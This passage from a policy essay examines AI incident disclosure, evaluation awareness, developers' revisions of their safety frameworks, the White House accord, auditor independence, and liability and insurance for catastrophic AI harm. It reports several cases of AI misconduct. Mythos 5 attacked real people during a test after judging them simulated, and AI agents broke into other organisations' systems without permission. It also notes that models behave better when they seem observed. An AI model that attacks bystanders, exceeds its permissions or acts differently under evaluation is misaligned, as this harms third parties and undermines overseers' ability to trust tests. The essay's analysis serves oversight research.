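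A reader could correct for the model's suspicion that it is being tested if the report also stated how that suspicion changed its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) credits Anthropic with trying to measure how often Claude Mythos 5.2 recognises tests and with admitting that this lowers its confidence in the results. But the company's report gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this recognition changes the model's behaviour.

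It isn't obvious whether a model behaves better or worse when it believes a situation is simulated. In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's own cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. A model that believes nothing is real may behave worse than it otherwise would. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a belief in a simulation explains away the misconduct. The investigators recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears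 to think it is being tested.

The investigation is also an example of useful disclosure. A government body published what had gone wrong in its own test, tried to reproduce it, and found similar results in models from other companies. Those companies could then check their own systems without waiting for an attack. But the institute published the report in late October, three months after the incident, and the investigation required close access to the models. Few outsiders have that access, and none of the American state laws gives independent researchers a general right to it.

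Developers could make their reports more reliable by comparing how models behave in staged tests with how they behave in ordinary use. This comparison depends on monitoring, so it will become less reliable if models become harder to oversee. Outside auditors face the same difficulty, but they can at least find out whether a developer ignored warnings from its own tests or left them out of its reports.

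### Evidence that would settle the question

California's first official totals of reported incidents, due in January 2027, will be of limited use to outsiders. A rise from one year to the next could reflect more incidents or more honest reporting. The anonymised totals also can't show whether the state received a warning before harm occurred.

A second, independent count of incidents would make the developers' reports much more useful. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, and auditors working separately find 20, 10 of which the developers also reported. The developers then reported half of the incidents the auditors found. If they reported half of all incidents, the true total is about 80. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate how many cases of a disease they have missed. The estimate is too low if both groups mostly notice the same conspicuous incidents, and the method requires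 them to agree on what counts as an incident. The compulsory audits in Illinois could supply the second count, as could further investigations like California's.

The value of disclosure as a policy depends on the share of dangerous cases it catches. In the earlier example, where a danger had a probability of 8%, disclosure was worth 3.6 if it caught half of those cases, but it would be worth 2.4 if it caught only a third.

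Investigators could also look back at each serious incident to find out who knew about the danger and when:

| What they find | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The developer disclosed a warning, and someone acted in time to limit the harm | Disclosure did its job |
| The developer disclosed a warning, and nobody acted | The law needs duties or powers to respond |
| The developer knew but did not disclose | The definitions are too narrow, or the developer evaded them, and audits may help |
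| The developer did not know | More disclosure would not have helped without better testing or monitoring |

Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. If the court agrees, and the company had kept those signs to itself, the attack belongs in the third row. One incident is not enough to judge disclosure by, but if most serious incidents belonged in the third or fourth row, the case for relying on disclosure would be much weaker.

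Successes will be harder to find, because a warning that works may leave no incident to investigate. The clearest evidence would be a case in which a developer read another's report, tested its own model for the same fault, and fixed it before anyone was hurt. Outsiders would need the dates of the report, the test and the repair to confirm this, but SB 53 does not specifically require developers to publish such records.

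## Do developers keep safety promises when they compete?

Disclosure laws let outsiders compare a developer's conduct with its promises, but the developer writes those promises and can rewrite them. Advocates of voluntary commitments expect reputation to enforce them, since a company that breaks its word may lose customers, staff and investors. The race models described earlier give reason to doubt this, because a developer in those models gains by cutting safety when a rival is close. Since 2023, developers have made and revised enough promises for outsiders to check both views against what developers have done.

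### From Seoul to published frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each promised to define the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep those risks within its own limits, but the pledge included no penalty for breaking it.

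By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a framework, including ten of the original 16, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was not one of those ten, and it still had no framework in mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The frameworks also differ in scope. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Nvidia and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use and don't focus solely on catastrophes.

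Developers' promises to stop development were much weaker than their promises to publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who would make the final decision. A developer that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise without pausing.

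xAI wrote a more precise condition and then found an exception to it. Its framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company explained that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, as Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports. Outsiders noticed only because xAI had named a number.

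### Permission to follow a careless rival

In October 2025, at least six frameworks measured some risks against what competitors had already released. Williams and colleagues collected the wording:

| Company | What the framework allowed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones | The added risk would be small |
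| OpenAI | Might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones | The rival's model would limit how far OpenAI could reduce the overall risk |
| Google DeepMind | Might relax security for a model no more capable than less secure public ones | No detailed reason |
| Meta | Counted a risk as critical only if its model would "uniquely enable" the harm | No detailed reason |
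| Microsoft | Considered how much a model added to the tools already available | No detailed reason |
| Amazon | Considered how much a model added to public research and existing tools | No detailed reason |

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it the same month. OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

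The reasoning is sensible for some dangers. If a criminal can already get the same help from a poorly protected model, protecting a second model achieves little. But Williams and colleagues point out that a developer first has to find out what the rival's model can do and which safeguards it has, and developers struggle to measure even their own models. Some harms also grow with the number of users. Suppose a chatbot with weaker safeguards has 100 million users and harms ten in every million, while one with stronger safeguards has 400 million users and harms two in every million. Together they harm 1,800 people. If the second chatbot's developer adopts the weaker safeguards, the total rises to 5,000.

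OpenAI's third condition would forbid that change if the company measured the effect correctly. The fourth is less protective than it sounds, because the least careful rival sets the minimum standard, which falls whenever that rival relaxes its safeguards again. However, Google DeepMind deleted a broader clause of this kind in September 2025. Under that clause, which was in its February 2025 framework, the company's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

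### Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It implied that the company would stop training and releasing models if it could not keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. The only exception was for an extreme emergency. Anthropic widened that exception into the clause in the table in October 2024, then rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge in February 2026.

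The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists measures the whole industry should take, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic attributes this to a collective action problem, in which pausing while others continued would let the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and cost Anthropic its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund describe a second reason in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

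Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It also began publishing regular risk reports, which cover some internal models, and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. But it now only recommends that the industry protect models from theft by the most capable states, where it once committed itself to that standard. What remains of the pause depends on competitors:

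| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead with a highly capable model | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models demonstrably contain the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

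The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival, which is the most dangerous case in the race models. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to. The second row also requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five, and each had an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all five would do so is about a third.

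Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's revision at first, but came to think it was better than a promise the company would not have kept. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they note that many people had taken the old pledge as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust and asks to what extent the company broke its promises.

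On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. This shows that a developer can change a threshold just as its models approach it, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was escaping a duty. The company did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and a long rewrite of the policy was presumably under way before February.

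The current threshold also leaves room for judgement. One way to cross it is for AI to progress at twice its previous best sustained rate, plausibly because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. In October, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That comes close to meeting the threshold, but Anthropic decides whether all the conditions are met.

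Laws that punish developers for ignoring their frameworks may not cover promises that go beyond legal requirements. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and Europe, and kept its voluntary framework for practices that go further (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. If regulators treat only these compliance documents as legally enforceable, the more ambitious promises will still depend on reputation and general laws against deceiving the public.

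### An independent scorecard

The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F against absolute standards, each in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades.

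| Company | Overall | Previous edition | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

"Existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The report concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. It also finds problems with who makes the decision. For example, OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

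The grades are more useful for comparing companies than for tracking one company's honesty. The Future of Life Institute cannot verify most of what companies tell it, and two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, affect comparisons with the previous edition. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, and its indicators include whether a company endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence and whether the company answered its survey. The finding about pause pledges doesn't depend on the grades, because anyone can compare successive versions of the published documents.

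### Voluntary testing by the government

Developers have also agreed to government tests. In August 2024, CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A June 2026 order provided for voluntary pre-release testing more generally.

Within days of Anthropic releasing its Fable 5 model in June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess it, and opened it to the public on 9 July, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter. A developer that has just seen the government suspend a competitor's model has a strong reason to accept such a request. It is therefore hard to say how voluntary OpenAI's cooperation was,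 and it is weak evidence of whether companies keep promises that nobody can enforce.

Outsiders also learn little from the tests. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) reported that technology companies and policy groups were complaining about the government's lack of openness, and that civilian and intelligence agencies seemed poorly coordinated. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Secrecy may stop developers from training their models to pass the tests, but the public can't tell whether the tests are demanding or whether officials hold every company to the same standard.

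### The White House accord

By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed an incident. On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the attacks.

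That same day, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

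1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

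Many of the frameworks give no one clear authority over the executives, a weakness that the fourth layer addresses. But the accord sets no minimum level of safety for models and creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism, though the text leaves open that laws might eventually follow.

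A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. It adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The task force's leaders warned companies that delayed reports and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". They plan a system for companies to report hacks and other failures, but discussed no new rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

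The accord had no dates until December, when the companies accepted some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
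| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

Deadlines make it easier to catch a company that does nothing. But companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every deadline without an auditor having examined any of its models.

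### Can a paid auditor be independent?

Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with employee-like access and the right to publish what they find. Anthropic could redact sensitive or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Krywko interviewed sceptics for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors need to question staff, because receiving a million documents can be as useless as receiving none. But he warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects commercial and political motives to influence what Anthropic redacts.

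Auditors also have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them, as Weil's example of the credit-rating agencies showed. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues compared pollution auditors whom factories chose and paid with auditors whom the researchers assigned at random, paid from a central fund, and whose work they checked. The second group reported far fewer false passes, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, as in the arrangement that did worse, although a pollution reading is much easier to check than a claim about a model's intentions.

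Anthropic's policy avoids some of this conflict. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms for their income, and the trust that appoints most of Anthropic's directors must approve them. The reports they get are almost unredacted, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. However, the policy requires this review only when a report covers a model above the research-automation threshold and omits important information. Otherwise, a review happens only if the trust asks for one.

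Auditors may find it harder to keep pace with AI development than to stay independent. At the rate METR has recently measured, the longest time horizon would grow about tenfold between yearly audits. Chiodo wants an audit team to include a specialist for every role in the development team, but such people are scarce. In August, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that frontier models behaved slightly differently depending on who appeared to be using them, and were more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An auditor working inside the company might therefore see better behaviour than customers do.

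A shared standards body could set common tests so that each auditor doesn't have to invent its own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Stockbrokers generally have to join the financial authority before they can deal with the public, and it can fine or expel them, but an AI developer could leave a voluntary body after failing a test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluations also need agreed measurements and a duty to fix the problems they find.

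### When slowing down together is illegal

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Hassabis has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that they would stop only if other leading companies, including Chinese ones, did too and everyone could verify it. American antitrust law makes a private agreement to do this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering its benefits.

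Safety has been a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. Encouragement from officials may not help either. In 1940 the Court held that government employees' tacit approval would not have protected oil companies that propped up prices. No court has ruled on an agreement to pause AI development. A court might allow one, but few company lawyers would want their company to be the test case.

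Rivals have more freedom to cooperate on other matters. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint technical standards against any harm to competition. In 2014, the federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Competitors may also lobby together for a law. The accord's regular meetings on best practice carry less antitrust risk than an agreed release date or the common ceiling on development that Pachocki suggested. Companies would probably need a rule that binds them all or an exemption from Congress to make either of those agreements, and the exemption would have to be narrow enough not to protect agreements on prices.

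### Kept, broken or rewritten

Safety promises have sometimes led companies to make real sacrifices. In 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model required them. It also gave up a Pentagon contract when the military demanded unrestricted use of its model. Smaller commitments have had effects too. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others, which suggests that someone was checking compliance. But its new policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, to avoid rushed work.

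The promise to stop has fared worst, and it would set a developer back the most in a race. Four leading American developers have weakened this pledge, and none had to break it openly because each could revise its own safety framework. Suppose a delay would cost a company $2 billion, while breaking the promise would carry a 50% chance of public discovery and $5 billion in lost business. The expected cost of breaking the promise is $2.5 billion, so the company would keep it. But if rewriting the promise costs only $1 billion in goodwill, the company rewrites it and avoids the delay without breaking a promise. A fine for breaking a framework makes rewriting still more attractive, unless a regulator also sets a minimum that the company can't rewrite.

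The evidence so far suggests that concern for reputation can hold developers to modest, visible duties, but probably not to a unilateral pause. Researchers could test this judgement if they had better records of when a developer's tests approached a threshold, when a rival released a comparable model, and when the developer changed its policy. If revisions clustered just before keeping a promise would have hurt the developer commercially, competition would be the likely cause. If a developer delayed a valuable model while a close rival went ahead, that would be strong evidence that a promise can hold under competition.

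The accord offers a more immediate comparison because Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign it. If the six signatories hire auditors, publish the auditors' findings and delay releases until they have fixed the problems, while similar companies outside the accord do not, the promise probably made a difference. If both groups behave alike, customers, courts or state laws more likely explain their behavior.

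## Can liability and insurance handle rare, very large losses?

An auditor hired under the White House accord loses nothing if it misses a danger, whereas an insurer would have to pay for the damage. Supporters of financial incentives therefore hope that insurers will charge careless developers enough to change their behavior. So far, insurers have put more effort into avoiding AI risks than into pricing them.

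### What an insurer needs

Insurers prefer risks with a long record of losses, which they can use to set premiums. Frontier AI has almost no such record. Five developers working for four years without a catastrophe provide 20 developer-years of experience. Even if each developer had a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. To rule out a yearly risk above 0.5% with 95% confidence, an insurer would need about 600 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 120 years for five developers. Expected claims on $200 billion of cover are $1 billion a year at a 0.5% risk and $28 billion at a 14% risk, so an insurer can't work out the right premium from the existing record. Models also change so quickly that past experience soon loses its relevance.

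Losses should also be independent. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the claims are independent, the total will rarely exceed $130 million. But if every client relies on the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion at once. Keeping $10 billion available at a cost of 5% a year would add about $500 million to annual premiums. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

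Finally, insurers need to be able to afford the worst case. They can ensure this by capping what a policy pays, but the developer then bears any losses above the cap, and the victims bear whatever the developer can't pay.

### Many exclusions and a little cover

The *Financial Times* also reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. WR Berkley's exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI, however small its part in a product. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions it had filed. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard exclusions for generative AI from Verisk, which drafts much of the industry's policy wording. These are optional, so their availability doesn't show how many clients have lost cover.

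By November 2026, however, AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). Other policies don't mention AI, and a think tank has warned that this silence could lead to disputed claims (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, thinks a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). AI now helps companies write advertisements and screen job applicants, so an insurer and its client could argue over whether almost any claim involves it.

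Most of these exclusions affect businesses that use AI, not the developers of frontier models. They are evidence that insurers find the risk hard to price, not that the risk is large.

New policies mainly cover failures that happen often enough to measure. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched one with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when a chatbot performs much worse than it did in its initial tests. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, offers up to $50 million of cover for losses caused by AI agents and links it to an audit standard, AIUC-1, that requires technical tests at least every quarter. This is close to the arrangement Weil wants, in which a client's test results affect what it pays. But the company that promotes the standard also profits from the insurance, and there isn't yet a public claims record to show that certified agents cause fewer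 losses.

Frontier developers can buy somewhat more cover. OpenAI had up to $300 million for new AI risks, according to one account in the *Financial Times* in October 2025, though another source put the figure much lower. That $300 million is 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. Trout considers $20 billion the most any company could buy, which would be 2% of the same loss.

### How nuclear insurance works

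Insurers have covered an industry like this before. In 1957 American insurers would offer no more than $60 million of cover for a nuclear reactor, and equipment makers were unwilling to risk unlimited claims. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited liability for an accident to $560 million and had the government stand behind $500 million of it. From 1975 a pool funded by the reactor operators gradually replaced the government's share. The present arrangement has two layers:

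| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happens | $500 million |
| Pool | The operators of all large reactors, after the accident | About $166 million per reactor, or $15.8 billion from 95 reactors |
| Losses above about $16.3 billion | Nobody automatically, since Congress decides what to do | No set amount |

Operators would pay the pool at most about $25 million per reactor per year, so collecting all of it would take more than six years. If damages exceed the cap, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary, but it does not guarantee further compensation. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to 2065. The pool has never had to pay, because the worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers only about $71 million.

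Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Developers would have strict and exclusive liability, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Because the liability would be exclusive, victims could not sue the developer's customers or suppliers, and insurers would not have to cover several companies for the same event.

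Trout gives another reason to require insurance, besides developers' limited assets. The developer that most underestimates the danger will tend to invest the most and move the fastest, so competition may favor developers that are wrong about risk. A premium makes each developer pay for the risk now, rather than act on its own guess about it.

Nuclear insurers also had too few accidents to learn from. They estimated risk by analyzing how a reactor could fail, and they sent engineers to inspect plants. Because they pooled their money, they didn't have to worry that a competitor would benefit from their safety research. Plant operators also set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

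This precedent is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much credit insurance deserves, because a federal regulator also licenses every reactor. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve will fail, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a model will deceive its operators. The pool also depends on having many members. Five frontier developers would have to pay about $3.2 billion each to match the reactor operators' $15.8 billion, and $40 billion each to raise $200 billion. If the accident bankrupted the developer responsible, the other four would owe $50 billion each.

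Somebody also has to decide which events qualify. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". The nuclear system faced this problem after the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators give up most of their legal defences only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and the regulator decided that the accident was not one.

### Is a cap a subsidy?

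Critics of Price-Anderson argue that the cap lets operators avoid paying for part of the risk they create. In 2023, Japan's government estimated the total cost of the Fukushima accident at about ¥23 trillion, or roughly $150 billion. Some of that is for dismantling the plant, which the American funds don't cover, but the rest still far exceeds the $16.3 billion cap.

Economists agree that the cap is worth something to operators but disagree about how much. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated its value at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 30 even though nuclear power has decades of operating experience, so estimates for AI will be even less reliable.

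Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a high cap combined with compulsory insurance can make developers pay more than they would now. This depends on the company. Take the earlier example of a developer that has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion loss:

| Developer's assets | Expected loss that others bear now | Expected loss that others bear with $200 billion of insurance and a cap at that amount |
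|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $9.5 billion a year | $8 billion a year |
| More than $1 trillion | Nothing | $8 billion a year |

The cap would therefore be a new subsidy for the richest companies, while the smaller developer would pay somewhat more than before. A legislature could avoid this by capping only the compulsory insurance and leaving a company's own assets at risk for losses above that level.

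Trout also argues that a cap far above $200 billion would not make developers take more care and would only lead them to develop less frontier AI. But if frontier AI isn't worth its full cost, including the risk to others, liability should reduce how much of it they develop. People who think its wider benefits are very large will be more willing to accept the cap.

### Courts and legislatures

Lawsuits against developers have so far concerned harms to individuals. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with most of her claims against Character.AI, whose chatbots her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he died by suicide. The judge allowed product liability claims and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused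 the death. Also in May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely accused a radio host of embezzlement, but the journalist who saw the accusation hadn't believed it.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so that October. The EU still has a revised directive on defective products, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. This directive treats software as a product and allows courts to presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim under it, and a developer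 can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that could matter a great deal for frontier AI.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. But experts doubt that existing US law covers AI agents that act against their developers' wishes. The main federal hacking law punishes intentional unauthorised access, and a developer whose agents escape may not have intended any. Negligence law often doesn't compensate purely financial losses when the victim has no prior relationship with the developer. A victim of a serious intrusion, such as Hugging Face after OpenAI's agents attacked it, could therefore have an uncertain claim.

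Congress has several proposals for filling the gap:

- The AI LEAD Act would make a developer liable if a claimant showed that it had failed to take reasonable care in designing its product, according to the text on Congress.wiki.
- A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents, in both civil and criminal law, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
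- Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as Hashim and colleagues describe it.

The SAFE AI Act fits the Hugging Face attack best, because the victim had no contract with OpenAI and the company had not intended the attack. Under the duty of care in the Senate draft of September 2026, senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). An official could enforce such a duty before anyone was hurt, but it would not by itself compensate a victim.

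Other bills would reduce liability in return for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 offered developers protection from lawsuits if they published information about their models (VentureBeat, 2025). In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from claims over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. To qualify, they would have to publish safety reports and show that they had not acted intentionally or recklessly, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). A developer that was careless but not reckless could then cause a disaster and owe nothing. Such bills would increase disclosure but weaken deterrence, so a legislature that wants both should be wary of them.

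### Proving that the model made the difference

A victim normally has to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Suppose criminals carry out four attacks a year without a certain model and five with its help. If all five look alike, the chance that the model caused any particular attack is one in five. Every victim would lose, so the developer would pay nothing, even for the attack it made possible. If the model raised the number to nine, the chance would be five in nine. Every victim could win, and the developer would pay for all nine attacks, including the four that would have happened anyway.

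Courts could instead award each victim a share of the damages equal to the probability, or 20% in the first case. In 1980 California's Supreme Court took a similar approach for women injured by a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women could not identify which company had made the drug, so the court ruled that each manufacturer could owe damages in proportion to its market share. That was reasonable because the drug was the same no matter which company made it. AI models have very different safeguards, so dividing damages by market share would charge careful and careless developers at the same rate.

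A deliberate crime by someone else can also break the legal link between a developer and the harm, unless the developer could have foreseen it. Disclosure laws may help victims here, because a company that has published tests of whether its model can assist a cyberattack will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen one. Since January 2026, California has also barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

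### When someone alters an open model

Causation is hardest to establish when a developer releases a model for download and somebody else changes it. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. If a criminal uses a model altered in this way to harm someone, the victim could in principle blame Meta, the person who altered it or the criminal.

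Under the Future of Life Institute's (2026) model bill, the original developer remains responsible unless a third party alters the AI model substantially and unforeseeably. People routinely remove safeguards from open models, so this would usually be foreseeable and the developer would have to pay. The new European directive shifts more responsibility to whoever substantially modifies the model, and it exempts free, open-source software supplied non-commercially.

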